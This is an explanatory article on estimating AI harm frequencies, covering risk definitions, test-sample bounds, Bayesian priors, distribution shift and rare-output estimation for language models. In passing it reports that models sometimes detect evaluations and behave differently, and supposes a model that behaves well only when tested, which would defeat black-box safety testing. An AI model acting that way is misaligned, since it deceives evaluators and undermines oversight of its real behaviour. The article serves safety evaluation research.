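# Estimating how often AI systems will cause harm when their future inputs are unknown

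## What the frequency of harm means for an AI system

Risk analysts commonly compute the risk from a technology as the frequency of a harm (how often it occurs per unit of use or time) multiplied by its severity (how much damage one occurrence does). Engineers can often estimate the frequency for a pump or bridge from years of records on similar ones. They have much less evidence for general-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT and other assistants built on large language models. These systems accept whatever text people type, their developers may replace the underlying models within months, and the number of harms depends partly on requests nobody has written yet.

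The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, also defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity (Article 3(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page). The wording comes from product safety. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, matches it almost word for word and traces it to a 1999 standards guide.

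Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that obligations under the Act grow with the assessed risk, yet the Commission has published no method for calculating it. They show that the word "combination" in the Act's definition of risk has several readings. The simplest is expected risk, which is the sum of each harmful event's probability multiplied by its severity. Under this reading, a very unlikely catastrophe can count as a minimal risk. They think the Act fits better with a severity-first reading, in which a regulator considers severity and then probability.

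Kaplan and Garrick, in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), objected to defining risk as likelihood multiplied by damage, an issue in the debate over nuclear reactors. The product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. They held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? They defined risk as the full list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and damage. From this list they drew a risk curve, which gives the probability of damage at or above each level. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to AI by estimating the probability that a model's response exceeds a given level of severity, under a stated distribution of prompts.

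Analysts need to estimate the frequency of harm separately for each level of severity. An analyst who knows how often an assistant gives rude answers still knows little about how often it gives answers that help a poisoner.

### The sum over inputs

For one defined harm, the expected number of occurrences is

$$\text{expected harms} = N \sum_x p(x)\, e(x)\, h(x)$$

Here $N$ is the number of uses, $x$ runs over all the inputs the system could receive, and $p(x)$ is the share of uses with input $x$. The elicitation probability $e(x)$ is the chance that the model responds to $x$ with the dangerous behaviour, and $h(x)$ is the chance that this response leads to the harm. Risk modellers often split these factors into longer chains of steps, but the structure stays the same.

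$N$, the exposure or denominator, is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred. The shares $p(x)$ together make up the input distribution, which software engineers call the "operational profile". *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021) credits that term to work by Musa in 1993. People determine both $N$ and $p(x)$ by deciding how much to use the system and what to ask it. Incentives influence these decisions. For example, a fraudster who earns money from phishing emails will request more of them than a curious student will.

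The elicitation probability is a property of the model. An assistant usually draws each word at random from probabilities that the model computes, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests and used a model to label the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the likeliest next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly drawn answers per request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. Rewording a request, with no attempt at trickery, could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. $x$ therefore has to stand for the exact text, including everything earlier in the conversation, not just the topic.

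Whether a dangerous answer does any damage depends on whether the user acts on it, whether a pharmacist or a spam filter catches the result, and how vulnerable the person affected is. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) adopts disaster research's division of risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and recommends it partly because each component suggests its own remedies. For example, age limits reduce exposure, and antivirus software reduces vulnerability. "Exposure" here means the people and things a hazard could reach, whereas in the sum above it is a count of occasions. The user's purpose matters a second time here, since the same paragraph on poisons is harmless if the user is a novelist researching a plot.

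In a hypothetical example, an assistant handles 100 million conversations a day. One in 10,000 of these, or 10,000 a day, contains a question about drug doses phrased in a way the model handles badly. The model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 100 of those questions, or 100 a day, and 1 in 50 dangerous answers injures someone, which makes 2 injuries a day. All the other conversations together produce about one dangerous answer a day, or about one injury every 50 days at the same injury rate. Nearly all the harm therefore comes from 0.01% of conversations. If a popular forum recommends that phrasing and it becomes ten times as common, injuries from it rise to 20 a day even though the model hasn't changed.

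Researchers can separate the effect of a model from the effect of its inputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past conversations with an OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. This kept the mix of inputs the same and changed only the model. They chose this design because most safety tests before release are poor guides to how often harm will occur. The tests cover too few uses, testers often pick prompts because they cause trouble, and models sometimes detect a test and behave differently.

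Standards for conventional software have largely avoided using frequencies. BSI's *Medical device software* page, which presents guidance on applying a medical risk standard to software, explains that software does not wear out and so does not fail at random, and that the probability of a defect causing trouble is very hard to estimate. Analysts therefore mostly have to judge such risks on severity alone. Similarly, aircraft developers have applied numerical failure targets only to hardware, according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025). For software, the guidelines require more rigorous development the worse the consequences of a failure would be.

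A fixed program does not wear out, but it still has a failure frequency, because it fails every time it gets a bad input and bad inputs arrive with some frequency. Pai defines the failure probability of a trained model as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs the model gets wrong. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same sum and equates it with the "probability of failure on demand" in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes it in words as the share of failures in an endless series of inputs, each picked independently from the operational profile. In all three works $e(x)$ is either 0 or 1, because an image classifier gives one fixed answer per image. For language models that sample their answers, $e(x)$ can also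 take values in between.

The difficulty of estimation remains, and most of it lies in the inputs that testers have not seen.

### Four kinds of unseen input

Some unseen inputs are ordinary requests that the test happened to miss. A tester who draws 5,000 conversations at random from the invented assistant's traffic will find an average of 0.5 badly phrased dose questions, and has a 61% chance of finding none. Because the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, a bigger sample helps, and testers can use sampling theory to calculate how much. Williams and colleagues make the same point about replaying real traffic, where coverage becomes largely a matter of sample size, though testers must still notice any misbehaviour in the sample.

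Others come from new kinds of use, such as when a hospital connects the assistant to its patient records or lonely teenagers take it up as a companion. The share $p(x)$ of the resulting inputs was zero or nearly zero at the time of the test, so a larger sample of the old traffic would not include them. Statisticians call such a difference between tested and actual inputs a distribution shift, and it is hard to rule out when people can adapt a system to tasks nobody trained it for. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, add that people can foresee a misuse without knowing how often it will happen. Analysts can predict that some users will trick a code-writing model into producing malware, but it is unclear how they could estimate the probability of this before large-scale release.

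Ordinary users choose their words without regard to the model's weak spots, but an attacker looks for them, so $p(x)$ rises where $e(x)$ is high. An average over past traffic then understates the danger, possibly by a great deal. An attacker can also send the same request many times. If a request draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries on average, it will probably look safe to a tester who sends it a hundred times, but someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

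The last kind arises from an agent's own earlier actions. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by running programs or browsing the web, and the result of each step becomes part of the input to the next. The input distribution therefore depends on the model. A new model that acts a little differently at step 3 will face different inputs from step 4 onwards, and logs of the old model's work won't contain them. Failures at different steps are also not independent, because a file the agent has wrongly deleted stays deleted for the rest of the task. If they were independent, a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per step would mean that a task of 200 steps failed 0.2% of the time. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that regenerating a single reply may miss the state of the tools and the way user and model adapt to each other over several turns. But preliminary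 experiments with more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, so the omission may matter less than expected for chat.

### Which event, and per what

If a model fails in 1 of 10 million conversations, a service that handles a billion conversations a day will have about 100 failures a day. A clinic that holds 10,000 conversations a year with the same model has about a 0.1% chance of at least one failure in a year. The company that runs the service has to deal with failures daily, while the clinic's director could reasonably plan as if none will happen, provided that the clinic's conversations resemble everyone else's. If the failures cluster in questions about medication, the clinic's failure rate will be higher than the overall rate.

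Gasiola and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain may mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days. It may also mean that the chance is 40% at any given moment, which makes rain at some point in the day almost certain. Article 3(2) similarly leaves open whether the probability of harm refers to one interaction or to any interaction during a year. A provider that can choose between these interpretations has a reason to pick the one that makes its system look safer. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations.

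The expected number of failures also differs from the chance of at least one. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The average is one harmful output a day, and in a footnote they equate this with the chance of at least one. If the queries are independent, that chance is about 63%, because some days have two or more harmful outputs and others have none. With $n$ independent uses and a failure rate $r$, the chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-r)^n$, which is close to $nr$ only while $nr$ is small, as it is for the clinic. The expected number is $nr$ whether or not the uses are independent. If the clinic's staff paste one fixed template into every conversation, failures will tend to come in batches or not at all, so the chance of any failure in a year falls below 0.1% while the expected number stays the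 same.

Aircraft engineers routinely make such conversions. Pai gives the example of a braking aid that must recognise no-entry signs at airports. The safety assessment allows the aid to fail to track a sign 4 times in 10,000 flights, and he halves that figure to get the rate per sign, because an aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight. For an assistant, the unit could be an answer, a conversation, a user or a task, and a conversation with twenty answers has twenty occasions for failure. The choice of event matters as much as the choice of unit. In the invented example above, counting dangerous answers gives a rate fifty times as high as counting injuries.

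### Chance, ignorance and calibration

An estimated failure rate such as 1 in 10 million has two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance variation, which no amount of study can remove. Even if the rate is exactly right, a service that handles a billion conversations a day will not have exactly 100 failures every day. If failures are independent, most days will have between 80 and 120. The second is uncertainty about the rate itself. Suppose an analyst thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 million or 19 in 100 million. The average is still 1 in 10 million, and the expected number of failures is still 100 a day, but the service will have either about 10 failures a day or about 190. More testing can show which of the two rates is correct.

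Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. When the frequency is unknown, they said, an analyst should state a probability for each value it might have. The analyst can always calculate a single number from those probabilities, but cannot recover them from the single number. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives the example of a hundred laboratory animals that all stay healthy on a low dose. The experiment rules out a high rate of illness, but the analyst still does not know which of the low rates is the true one.

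People disagree about how to estimate the frequency of a harm that has never occurred. A strict frequentist, as Gasiola and colleagues describe the position, may put the probability at zero, which would give providers a reason to collect as little data as possible. A Bayesian starts from a prior estimate and lowers it as experience accumulates without the harm, but never reaches zero. Kaplan and Garrick used the Bayesian approach even for scenarios that nobody has thought of. They added an "other" category to their list of scenarios and treated the fact that nothing in it has happened yet as evidence about its frequency. Zanotti and colleagues in effect object that some uncertainty about general-purpose AI is "severe", meaning that no one can put a meaningful number on it. A Bayesian can always produce a number, so the dispute is about how useful that number is, which depends on whether anyone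 can check it.

The test for probability estimates is calibration, which means that they match how often the events occur over many cases that someone can check. Suppose a forecaster makes 200 separate predictions, each giving a 10% chance that some misbehaviour will become more common after a model's release. If about 20 come true, the forecasts are calibrated at that level, though chance could easily make the count 15 or 25. If 60 come true, events given a 10% chance happened 30% of the time, so the forecasts were too low. Williams and colleagues apply a related standard, which they call rate calibration, to the prevalence of a misbehaviour (the share of answers that show it). It measures how close the predicted prevalence comes to the prevalence they measure after release.

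Checking a claimed failure rate requires observing failures. The company with a billion conversations a day could test a claimed rate of 1 in 10 million within a day, if it can recognise the failures and has counted its conversations. Outsiders usually lack that count. At the same rate, the clinic would wait a thousand years, on average, for its first failure. If a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to a single catastrophe next year and it doesn't happen, the outcome fits 0.1% almost exactly as well as it fits 0.001%, and only slightly better than it fits 5%.

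## What a test with few or no failures can prove

A tester draws 300,000 conversations at random from an assistant's traffic, has a new model answer them all, and finds no dangerous answers. The model may never fail on such traffic, or it may fail so rarely that no failures happened to occur in the test. No statistical method can distinguish these two cases, but the tester can work out which failure rates would have made zero failures unlikely.

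### The rule of three

If a model fails in a share $r$ of uses and the tests are independent, the chance that $n$ tests all come out clean is $(1-r)^n$. This chance shrinks as $r$ grows. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $r$ at which the chance has shrunk to 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n \ln(1-r) = \ln 0.05$, and $\ln 0.05$ is very close to $-3$. For small $r$, $\ln(1-r)$ is very close to $-r$. The bound is therefore

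$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 300,000 clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which would mean 10,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) tabulate both versions for engineers in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. To show that software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, a tester needs 3,000 clean tests at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99%. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

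If the test produces a few failures, the tester looks for the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer.

| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Bound after 300,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1 in 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 1 in 39,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1 in 18,000 |

Ten failures in 300,000 tests give an estimated failure rate of 1 in 30,000, with an upper bound less than twice as high. If there are no failures, the tests give only an upper bound, and the true rate could be a thousand times lower.

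The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that software whose failure rate is worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. This does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being better than the bound. If a developer tests 100 models that are all slightly worse than the bound, about five will pass, and none of those five will be better than the bound.

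### What the rule takes for granted

Assessors told Ladkin and Littlewood that many developers put the trouble-free hours from their logs into the formula and declare their software reliable. This generally doesn't work, because the formula holds only if the tests are independent, the failure rate stays constant, testers notice every failure, and the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs in use.

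Test results are not independent if a tester gets 300,000 answers by sampling 1,000 answers to each of 300 prompts. With only 300 prompts, the test has a 74% chance of missing a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 prompts. Results are also not independent when a system receives runs of similar inputs, so that failures come in clusters. Salako and Zhao use a model in which one failure can make a failure on the next input more likely. At the extreme, a system that handles its first input correctly handles all the others correctly too, so a million tests without a failure provide no more evidence than one.

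Even a slight doubt that failures are independent limits how much confidence testing can justify. For example, an assessor might give a 90% chance that a system never fails, a 9% chance that it fails too often with independent failures, and a 1% chance that it fails too often with failures so clustered that it would pass the whole test. Tests without failures can rule out the second possibility but not the third, so the assessor's confidence that the system never fails can't exceed 90/91, or 98.9%, however long the test. Salako and Zhao applied a fuller version of this reasoning to a nuclear power plant's protection system and concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

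Someone testing a language model can also miss failures, because they usually rely on a grader to find them. If the grader catches 60% of dangerous answers and flags none in n tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5/n rather than 3/n, and the tester can calculate this only if they know the 60% figure. Graders also flag harmless answers by mistake. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 harmless answers will produce about 30 false alarms in 300,000 tests, and someone has to check them by hand.

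The failure rate stays constant only while the software stays the same. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) argues that engineers should treat a safety-critical program as new after every fix and count only the tests passed since then. A bad fix can introduce a fault of any size, and earlier tests give no evidence about it. The argument seems at least as strong for a language model, since retraining it to remove one dangerous answer may change its behaviour on many unrelated inputs.

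Testing can still support modest claims under these conditions. To have 99% confidence that software fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, engineers need to test it on about 46,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood reports that engineers tested the reactor shutdown software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, on that scale, but only after the regulator had licensed it. The tests available at licensing were not statistically representative of real demands, and experts had to combine them with other evidence. They agreed on a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands rather than the 1 in 10,000 that the designers originally wanted, and a review of the whole plant found this sufficient.

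Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful about small programs. Showing with 99% confidence that a program fails at most 1 time in a million takes 4.61 million tests without a failure. His team's automated system ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine could finish in under eight minutes. Most of that time went on checking the answers against a formal specification, as the software alone could handle about a million cases a second per core. Developers can also run many copies of a language model at once, but they have no formal specification of a safe answer to check against.

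### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft regulators and other authorities demand far lower failure rates for some software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system that may fail with a probability of 1 in a billion during a ten-hour flight, or on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure if they ran one copy of the system, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

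A test that stops at the first failure is also unreliable. If it has a 5% chance of rejecting a good system, it has a better than even chance of accepting one that fails ten times too often. To reduce the chance of accepting such a system to about 1%, the testers must wait for three failures, which takes an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies. A test without a failure would take just as long under the rule of three, which requires 30 billion hours in total across the copies.

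Butler and Finelli examined two ways to avoid such long tests. One is to extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, but the last one would take about 340,000 years to show up.

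Littlewood found diminishing returns of this kind in every data set his centre had analysed. For one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later fixes prevent fewer failures. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Individually they hardly matter, but a program can have many of them.

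The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail on 1 input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Testers could then measure each version's failure rate separately and calculate the joint rate from the results. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood explains that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to test the combined system for as long as they would a single program.

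Developers who add a filter to a language model face the same problem, because an unusual wording may get past both the model's training and the filter. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 uses and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous answers, the two together would fail once in 10 million uses if their failures were independent.

Systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at a tenth of a second per test, checking the aircraft requirement would take an expected 1.32 years for a system that receives one input a day, and 16 days for one that receives one a month. They set this case aside because flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second.

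To support a claim of at most one expected failure in some period, a tester needs about three times as many tests as there will be uses in that period, all without a failure. For a clinic with 10,000 conversations a year, 30,000 such tests support a claim of at most one expected failure a year. For a popular AI assistant with a billion conversations a day, the same claim requires about 1.1 trillion tests. Even at a tenth of a cent each, these would cost $1.1 billion, and the developer would have to repeat them for the next model. The same calculation applies to self-driving cars, with miles in place of conversations.

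### How prior beliefs change the answer

Software that has run for some number of hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running that long again before it fails, according to Littlewood's summary of a result he and Strigini published in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993).

Their argument is Bayesian, with a prior that gives a probability to each possible failure rate. If the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, the chance that $m$ clean uses will follow $n$ clean tests is about

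$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

When $m$ equals $n$, this is one half. After 300,000 clean tests, the clinic has a 97% chance of a year without a failure, while the service with a billion conversations a day has a 0.03% chance of a day without a failure.

This flat prior gives a 95% bound of almost exactly 3/n, the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to very low rates, lowers the bound to about 1.9/n. Evidence from similar systems can lower it much further. If that evidence is equivalent to 2.7 million tests without a failure, another 300,000 bring the bound to 1 in a million, instead of the 1 in 100,000 they would give under the flat prior. But nine-tenths of the support for the lower bound then comes from the prior, and anyone who doubts that the systems are similar will still use 1 in 100,000.

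An assessor rarely has grounds for a complete prior but may be able to defend one statement about it. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, starts from that one statement. Salako and Zhao give the example of 90% confidence that a program fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, based partly on the strict standard its developers had to meet. Infinitely many priors are consistent with this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to whatever the assessor wants to claim.

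For example, suppose an assessor can defend 90% confidence that a model fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, because those are the rates at which a good model is most likely to fail the test and a bad one is most likely to pass. Even then, about 830 tests without a failure raise confidence in the claim to 95%, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three.

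Testing cannot raise the same assessor's confidence in the original claim of 1 in 10,000. The worst prior now puts the good model at exactly that rate and the bad model just above it. Both pass equally often, so the confidence stays at 90% after any number of clean tests. For a stricter claim, such as 1 in 20,000, the worst-case confidence is zero, because the assessor has defended no claim about rates that low.

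Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the worst case for predictions of future use. In their method, an assessor divides the possible failure rates into ranges and gives each range a probability. The worst prior puts all of a range's probability on a single failure rate within it. They stress that the method is conservative only for a particular claim. The worst prior for a prediction about the next million uses differs from the worst prior for a bound on the failure rate, so the assessor must repeat the calculation for each claim.

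Their formula gives high confidence when an assessor starts out 90% sure that a system never fails. The chance that a clean record continues for the same length again is then at least 97.4%, and the chance that it continues for ten times its length is at least 92.7%. The flat prior gives only 50% and 9%, because it makes a nearly perfect system extremely unlikely, which is itself a strong assumption. Almost all the confidence in a long clean future therefore comes from the initial 90%. Engineers might defend that figure for a simple shutdown circuit, but it's hard to see what evidence could support it for a language model that accepts any text.

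### When use differs from the test

All these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical. They give the example of critical software in which a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, and the program stops doing its normal job. Operating records usually leave this mode out. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the program will occasionally fail, even though the inputs match the old record in every other respect.

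Even a very large test of an AI model can greatly underestimate its failure rate if the test contains too few of the inputs that cause failures. For example, a model might always fail on questions in one dialect and never fail on anything else. If these questions make up 1 in 2 million test inputs but 1 in 1,000 inputs in use, a test of a million inputs has a 61% chance of including none of them. The tester would then report an upper bound of 3 failures per million inputs, but the true rate in use would be 1 in 1,000, about 330 times higher.

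The tester's arithmetic is correct, since the failure rate on the test distribution is 1 in 2 million, well within the bound. With 6 million tests, the tester would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. But the tester would still estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 2 million, unless they noticed what the failures had in common and asked how often that would occur in use.

If the tester knows how much the two distributions can differ, they can widen the bound to allow for the difference. When no input is more than $K$ times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most $K$ times the failure rate in the test, so the bound becomes $3K/n$. In the example, $K$ is 2,000 and the bound is 6 in 1,000. Only 1,000 tests without a failure would have given a tighter bound, 3 in 1,000, if their inputs had been drawn from the distribution in use. If some inputs that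 occur in use never appear in the test distribution, $K$ is infinite and the method gives no bound.

A different correction uses the share of traffic that has changed. If a share $s$ of the inputs in use differs from the test distribution, the failure rate in use is at most $3/n + s$, because at worst the model fails on all the changed inputs. In the example, $s$ is 0.1%, so the corrected bound is just over 1 in 1,000, very close to the true rate. Without knowing more about the changed inputs, the tester can't justify a bound below 1 in 1,000, even with a billion tests.

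Testing each class separately works better. If a tester runs 3,000 tests in one class and sees no failures, they can put that class's failure rate below 1 in 1,000, whatever share of traffic the class later makes up. In the dialect example, the first test in the class would have revealed the problem. But testers have to think of the class first, and their test inputs have to resemble the real inputs in that class.

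Littlewood wrote that engineers could not yet use tests of a program in one environment to predict its reliability in another, and noted that an operating system's reliability can differ greatly between sites. An AI assistant's reliability is likely to differ in the same way between a hospital and a games company.

### A limit on random black-box tests

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, February 2026) presents a theorem about the problem of rare input classes. It covers passive black-box testers, who see only a model's outputs, draw $m$ inputs independently from a test distribution, and have no access to the inputs the model receives in use.

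It compares a safe model with an unsafe one under these assumptions:

- The two models behave identically on all inputs outside a special set.
- On inputs in the special set, their outputs differ so completely that a single answer reveals which model it is.
- The special set makes up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs but at least a larger share $\delta$ of inputs in use.

Harm is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and $L$ is the difference in the unsafe model's average harm between special and ordinary inputs. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the average harm in use, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

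$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is the chance that the test contains no special inputs when their share is exactly $\varepsilon$. If it contains none, both models give the same answers, so the tester must give the same estimate for both. But their true average harms differ by at least $\delta L$, so the estimate must be wrong by at least $\delta L/2$ for one of them. The proof uses the weaker bound of $\delta L/4$.

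In the dialect example, $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 2 million, $\delta$ is 1 in 1,000 and $L$ is 1. By the theorem, the expected error after a million tests is at least 1.5 in 10,000, about 50 times the bound the tester reported. The error shrinks once the test is large enough to include special inputs. Srivastava calculates that if special inputs make up 1 in 1,000 test inputs, 2,996 tests have a 95% chance of including at least one, in line with the rule of three. But a tester who doesn't know $\varepsilon$ can't tell whether the test was large enough.

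The assumption about shares often holds for real systems. Srivastava gives two examples. Testers tried a language model on very little abusive language, although some users write almost nothing else. A self-driving car's tests included few snowy roads, although its owner lives where it snows. A careful tester could have foreseen both differences and tested for them, so the assumption is more worrying for uses that nobody has foreseen.

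The assumption that the models behave identically everywhere else is more doubtful. A model that gives a dangerous answer to one oddly worded question about drug doses will probably answer some similar questions badly too, and a tester might notice those answers. But wording mattered so much in the tests by Angell and colleagues that a tester who tries a similar wording may still see nothing wrong. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them would come closer to meeting the assumption.

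Assuming that a single answer reveals the unsafe model makes the tester's task easier, because real models often fail on an input only some of the time. If the unsafe model fails on 1 in 100 answers to special inputs, and otherwise answers like the safe one, a random test is 100 times less likely to reveal it.

Srivastava acknowledges that the theorem describes worst cases and does not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The theorem shows that passive black-box tests can't guarantee a low failure rate in use for every possible model, but not how often ordinary training produces a model like the unsafe one. It also does not apply to testers who know which inputs to expect in use, or who can examine the model's internal calculations as well as its answers.

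## Computing the probability of outputs too rare to sample

Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how likely a model is to produce an output so rare that a random sample would almost never include it, given a fully specified input distribution. Because researchers know the distribution exactly, they can do better than random testing by favoring the inputs most likely to cause the output, then correcting for that choice. They can also use the model's internal calculations to measure how close it came to producing the output when it didn't.

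Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed this problem for language models, after others had studied it for image classifiers. They write the unknown probability as

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1]$$

Here $D$ is the input distribution, $M(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$, and $C$ is a test that gives 1 for the rare output and 0 for any other. This probability corresponds to the $\sum_x p(x)\,e(x)$ part of the sum for expected harms and leaves out whether the output goes on to hurt anyone. A random sample of ordinary size nearly always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 100 billion billion. At a billion uses a day, the first would mean a failure every ten days on average, and the second a failure about every 270 million years.

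### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, a tester draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output common, then uses weights to undo the alteration:

1. Choose an altered distribution $q$ under which the output is much more likely than under the original distribution $p$.
2. Draw $n$ inputs from $q$ and run the model on each.
3. Give each input that produces the output (a "hit") the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, and give all other inputs zero.
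4. Add up the weights and divide by $n$.

The result is right on average because

$$\sum_x p(x)\,C(M(x)) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(M(x))$$

The left side is the probability the tester wants, and the right side is the average weight over draws from $q$. The equation holds as long as $q$ gives nonzero probability to every input that can produce the output under $p$.

Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million, and the tester finds an altered distribution under which 10% of draws produce it (hits). The average weight of a hit is then 0.00001. A thousand draws give about 100 hits, whose weights add up to about 0.001. Dividing that sum by the 1,000 draws gives an estimate of about one in a million. With plain sampling, the tester would need about 100 million draws to get 100 hits.

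To calculate a weight, the tester must know the input's exact probability under both distributions. Wu and Hilton made this easy by drawing each input token (a word or piece of a word) independently. If the altered distribution raises a token's probability at one position from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, that token contributes a factor of 1/100. The weight is the product of the factors for all positions.

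The ideal altered distribution would produce only hits, in their original proportions. Every weight would then equal the unknown probability, and a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing the probability, so testers use an approximation. A poor approximation can mislead them. Suppose half of the one-in-a-million probability comes from hits that make up 10% of the altered distribution, and the other half from hits that make up only 1 in 10,000 of it. There is a 90% chance that a thousand draws will include none of the second kind. The tester then sees about 100 hits with similar weights and reports 1 in 2 million, half the true figure, with no sign that anything is missing. If one hit of the second kind does turn up, its large weight pushes the estimate to more than five times the true figure. The estimate is right on average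 over many repetitions of the test, but testers usually run it only once.

Wu and Hilton built altered distributions in two ways. The first method uses gradients, which show how much changing the token at each position would raise the model's score for the target output, and makes the helpful tokens more common. It treats each position separately, so it can miss combinations, such as an output that appears only when the last two tokens of the input match. The second method can pick up combinations because it changes an input one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with high scores for the target.

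### Extrapolating from internal values

Importance sampling still requires the tester to find inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which requires no such inputs. A language model turns its input into successive layers of internal values, called activations, and then into a score for every token it could output next. A researcher records some of these values on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and uses that distribution to calculate the probability of values that would produce the rare output.

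The simplest version uses the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. For example, the gap may average 9.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2. The target has the highest score only when the gap is zero, which is 4.75 standard deviations from the average. If the gap follows a normal curve, the probability of this is about one in a million. If it follows a logistic curve, which is also bell-shaped, with the same average and standard deviation, the probability is about 1 in 5,500. The answer therefore depends heavily on the shape of the tail, where the researcher has little or no data.

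Wu and Hilton's main version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final internal state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other input, and counts how many combinations would produce the target. A sample of 65,536 inputs yields about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is reliable only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

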